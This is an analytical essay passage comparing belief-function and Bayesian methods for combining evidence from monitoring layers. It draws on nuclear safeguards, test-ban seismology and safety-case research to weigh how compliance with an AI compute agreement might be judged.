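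An example with one monitoring layer shows how the two methods can start from the same probability of violation and diverge after an alarm. Suppose the base rate of violation lies between 0.5% and 2%. As a mass function, this puts 0.005 on violation, 0.98 on compliance and 0.015 on unknown. The pignistic probability of violation, which splits the unknown mass equally between violation and compliance, is then 1.25%. A uniform Bayesian prior over the same interval also gives 1.25%. If a layer with a known detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% raises an alarm, the Bayesian probability rises to 36%, while the generalized Bayesian theorem and Dempster's rule, used together, give a pignistic probability of 47%.

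The difference arises because the alarm moves nearly all the unknown weight to violation. Less than 0.01 is left on unknown, so it hardly matters how the analyst divides it. The order of the steps does affect the result, and an accused state would have good reason to ask which order she used. If she converts the base rate to 1.25% before combining it with the alarm, she gets the Bayesian's 36%. If she waits until afterwards, as Smets recommends, she gets almost the same answer as someone who assumed the highest base rate from the start.

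*A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019) applies belief functions to computer networks, a setting closer to that of a network tap. The protocol selects one of four rules based on whether the list of possible attacks is complete, whether at least one sensor is unreliable, and whether the reports conflict, checked in that order. In an invented example, two sensors try to distinguish three kinds of attack. Dempster's and Smets's rules rank the second attack as most likely, by 43% to 42%. A rule that assumes only that at least one sensor is right ranks the first attack as most likely, by 38% to 37%.

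El-Mahassni writes that Bayesian approaches cannot allow for ignorance in the way these rules do, but he did not run one on the example. His printed weights for the first sensor sum to 0.7, and assigning the missing 0.3 to "unknown" reproduces his combined masses. If the analyst adds that 0.3, treats each sensor's plausibilities as likelihoods and gives the attacks equal base rates, Bayes' rule makes the second attack the most likely, at 42% against 41% for the first. The order would reverse if the first attack were 3% more common than the second. For reports as evenly balanced as these, knowing how often each attack occurs would help more than a protocol for choosing a rule.

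Bayesian researchers have also tried to estimate unknown detection rates from the sensors' own data. *A Bayesian approach to estimating detection* does this for maritime surveillance, where several sensors survey the same region at the same time. In a simplified example, one sensor finds 60 ships, another finds 50, and 40 ships appear on both lists. The first sensor found 40 of the second's 50 ships, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The second found 40 of the first's 60, which suggests 67%. The estimated total is 60 × 50/40 = 75 ships, including five that both sensors missed. The full method produces a probability distribution for the total without needing the true number in advance.

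Like Hui and Walter's method for medical tests, this method needs many real targets, which a treaty body can't be sure of having. The simplified version also assumes that the sensors miss targets independently, which a treaty body can't be sure of either.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have a longer history of combining evidence about states that may be cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the mid-1990s it explored using its information systems to detect undeclared activities. A 1995 proposal described this work as gathering evidence that no such activities were taking place, and used belief functions to combine evidence from different sources into a level of assurance. It supplied the theory for a new information tool.

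This kind of assurance comes from finding no indicators, so it depends on how often a real secret enrichment plant would have produced one, and belief functions can't supply that rate.

Gao and Deng (2019), in *An evidential evaluation of nuclear safeguards*, address the many missing values that a safeguards evaluation can involve. They assign each missing value to a set of several possibilities instead of choosing one, which is more honest than filling in an average. However, an expert could usually have provided the values missing from an evaluation, whereas nobody knows the detection rate of an untested layer.

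Newton's *Hints and Evidence* (2024) deals most directly with untested technology. Newton, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects to evaluating arms-control exercises by adding up the performance and weaknesses of separate components, because this leaves out the effects of interactions between them. Methods that rely on historical performance data also work poorly for new technologies. His framework therefore uses the *theory of hints*, a version of Dempster–Shafer theory in which each conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold. The belief in a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations of assumptions that would prove it. In the simple example of Shafer's friend Betty, the only assumption is that she is reliable.

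For a data centre, the assumptions might be that the declared chips are all the chips on the site, that the network tap captures all the traffic between them, and that nobody has tampered with the tap. If each assumption is 90% probable and they are independent, the belief that the tap's evidence is sound is 0.9³, or 73%. Strengthening the seals on the tap would raise the probability of the third assumption, and a treaty designer could compare that gain with the gain from a better count of the chips. But if one person could both hide chips and tamper with the tap, the assumptions would tend to fail together, and multiplying their probabilities would no longer be valid.

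Newton applied the framework to variations on a simple hypothetical inspection and showed how it can identify the preferable ones. Comparing designs requires less accurate probabilities than accusing a state of a violation, because a designer who overestimates every probability to the same degree may still choose the best design. An inspectorate that made the same error could accuse an innocent state. Because the inspection was hypothetical, Newton's work does not show that the higher-ranked designs catch more violators.

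### The test ban

The most detailed treaty application concerns the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitors must distinguish explosions from earthquakes. *Probabilistic Integration of Seismic, Hydroacoustic and Infrasonic Data* (Der, McGarvey and Shumway, 2000) describes a working program for this task. The program combines nine sources of evidence, which seismologists call discriminants. Six are features of the seismic record, and the other three are the event's location, whether underwater microphones detected it, and whether low-frequency sound sensors detected it. The program chooses among five types of event: a single explosion on land, an underwater explosion, a quarry blast, a mine burst and an earthquake.

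A single discriminant can rarely identify one type, and here sets of answers are useful. Suppose one discriminant compares long-period with short-period waves, and it puts 0.8 on "some kind of explosion" and 0.2 on "earthquake or mine burst". Another looks for the regular pattern in the spectrum that quarry blasts and underwater explosions leave. It finds little sign of this, and puts 0.3 on "quarry blast or underwater explosion" and 0.7 on the other three types. These weights are invented. Dempster's rule gives:

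| | Weight before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Single explosion on land | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Quarry blast or underwater explosion | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Earthquake or mine burst | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | discarded |

The two discriminants together point to a single explosion on land, although neither could isolate it.

Der and colleagues chose belief functions because a full Bayesian calculation needs prior probabilities and the joint distribution of all the measurements, which are seldom available. Their program avoids only some of these requirements. To obtain the masses, they fit a bell curve to each discriminant's past values for each type or group of events, then read off the curves' heights at the new event's value. A Bayesian would use the same curves as likelihoods. The program treats the discriminants as independent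 instead of using their joint distribution. They acknowledge that independence is less clear for two of the seismic ratios, because both use the same early-arriving wave.

Most importantly, the program leaves out the base rate, which can determine the answer. A Bayesian who reads the example's weights as likelihoods and considers all five types equally common gets a 42% probability of a single explosion on land. If earthquakes are 100 times as common as each other type, the probability is 3.7%. Der and colleagues warn that arbitrary assumptions about priors may bias the results. But reading the 0.60 as the chance of an explosion would also be a mistake, and a larger one if most seismic events are earthquakes.

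The program was tested on two invented events, with simulated measurements based on published research. The first event's measurements all fitted a single explosion, and support for that explanation rose steadily as the program added discriminants. The second event's measurements contradicted each other, and support for a single explosion rose at first, then fell sharply as conflicting evidence was added. The best fit was a mine tremor, but even that had a low probability. The program can also repeat the calculation many times with slightly different masses, which shows how much the result depends on sparse regional data.

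Der and colleagues conclude that the output imitates human reasoning well. Matching human reasoning is a much weaker test than identifying real events correctly, and they did not run a Bayesian calculation for comparison. The program has no separate category for nuclear explosions because these discriminants can't distinguish them from large chemical ones. Proving that an explosion was nuclear would require other evidence, such as a release of radioactive material. Neither this program nor Newton's framework has been tested on a known treaty violation.

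A later user could fix much of this for earthquakes and explosions, because seismologists can compile and label records of past events in a region and count how often the program identifies them correctly. The developers of monitoring layers for an AI agreement can do the same with planted violations, but they have no past violators to label.

### The case against calculating a number

Engineers face a related problem when they decide whether a system such as a railway or an offshore platform is safe enough to use. In some industries, the operator must write a *safety case*, which combines test reports and other evidence with an argument that the system will work as intended. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of these proposals for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for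 Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives, five used Bayesian networks, and one used a weighted average.

Only two of the twelve techniques came with an empirical assessment. More often, the people proposing a technique worked through an example in which it gave a believable answer, as Der and colleagues did with their two invented events. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, then looked for similar cases in which the same technique gave an implausible answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve: five of the six related to Dempster–Shafer theory, three of the five Bayesian ones, and the weighted average. Switching theories would therefore not have solved the problem.

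One of the Bayesian proposals calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a mathematical proof that the software meets it. If the specification is known to be wrong, even a perfect proof is worthless, but an average with equal weights would still give middling confidence. Averaging would cause the same error in monitoring if an analyst combined full confidence in her analysis of a network tap's data with no confidence that the tap was connected.

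Graydon and Holloway suggest trying extreme cases first when assessing a new technique. Some methods for combining layers fail in extreme cases such as the unplugged layer and Zadeh's two doctors. An analyst can avoid each of these errors once she knows about it, but others may remain.

A counterexample also has limits as evidence, because a technique that sometimes fails may still do better on average than unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway accept that someone could claim this, but they say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could confirm it. They conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service, but they do not say that nobody should ever quantify confidence.

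For an AI agreement, this leads to a fourth option besides belief functions, Bayesian models and ranges, which is to decide without reducing the evidence to a number. The validation that Graydon and Holloway ask for would need a record of real violations, which does not exist. Until it does, a government could examine the reports and hear arguments about what each layer might have missed before reaching a decision. This would avoid relying on a figure such as 6.2%, which looks more precise than the assumptions behind it. Officials who see only the figure may not ask whether the layers share a blind spot, and accounting for one could move the figure below the threshold.

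Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend the use of numbers. Any decision to put a system into service balances cost against confidence, and they observe that this balance is often informal, "if stated at all". Words can also hide disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. But Bloomfield and Rushby also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, and managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

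In the three-layer example, a panel that refuses to calculate anything still relies on unstated weights. Suppose it decides not to inspect after one alarm and two silences. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, that decision makes sense only if the probability of those reports during a violation is at most 0.10. If the panel members think the layers are mediocre and err independently, they should have inspected. They may instead believe that violations are rarer than 1%, or that an inspection is more costly than the threshold implies. Unless the panel states its numbers, the other parties can't tell which belief led to the decision, so they can't challenge it. A panel that decides case by case could also treat two states differently on the same evidence without noticing.

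This reply shows that a government should state its weights. It doesn't show that any formula for combining them is reliable, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own experience supports some caution. Their earlier methods multiplied the confidence in each claim that an argument relies on, or, if the claims might be related, added up the doubts:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each claim)

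If an argument relies on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives about 60% confidence in the conclusion, and adding the doubts gives 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby now regard both methods as too conservative for general use, because confidence in the conclusion is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. Their new method takes into account why an argument has several claims. Two claims may cover different circumstances, or they may support the same conclusion in different ways. In the second case, the additional claim should raise confidence. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method, but this is their own assessment.

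The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability only after checking that the argument is logically sound and searching for facts that would defeat it. They treat the probability as a subjective judgment and use it to find weak points and to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add. Inspectors under a monitoring agreement could follow the same order, asking whether a tap was connected and whether the operator could have avoided it before calculating a probability.

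Bloomfield and Rushby also check how well each piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One of the measures they mention is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For the claim that a site complies, a silent layer with a 2% false-alarm rate scores

log [0.98 / (1 − d)]

In base 10, the formula gives 0 if the layer detects 2% of violations, about 1 if it detects 90%, and about 2 if it detects 99%. Filling in the formula forces an analyst to notice that nobody has measured the detection rate, d, which a panel can overlook if it simply calls the silence "reassuring".
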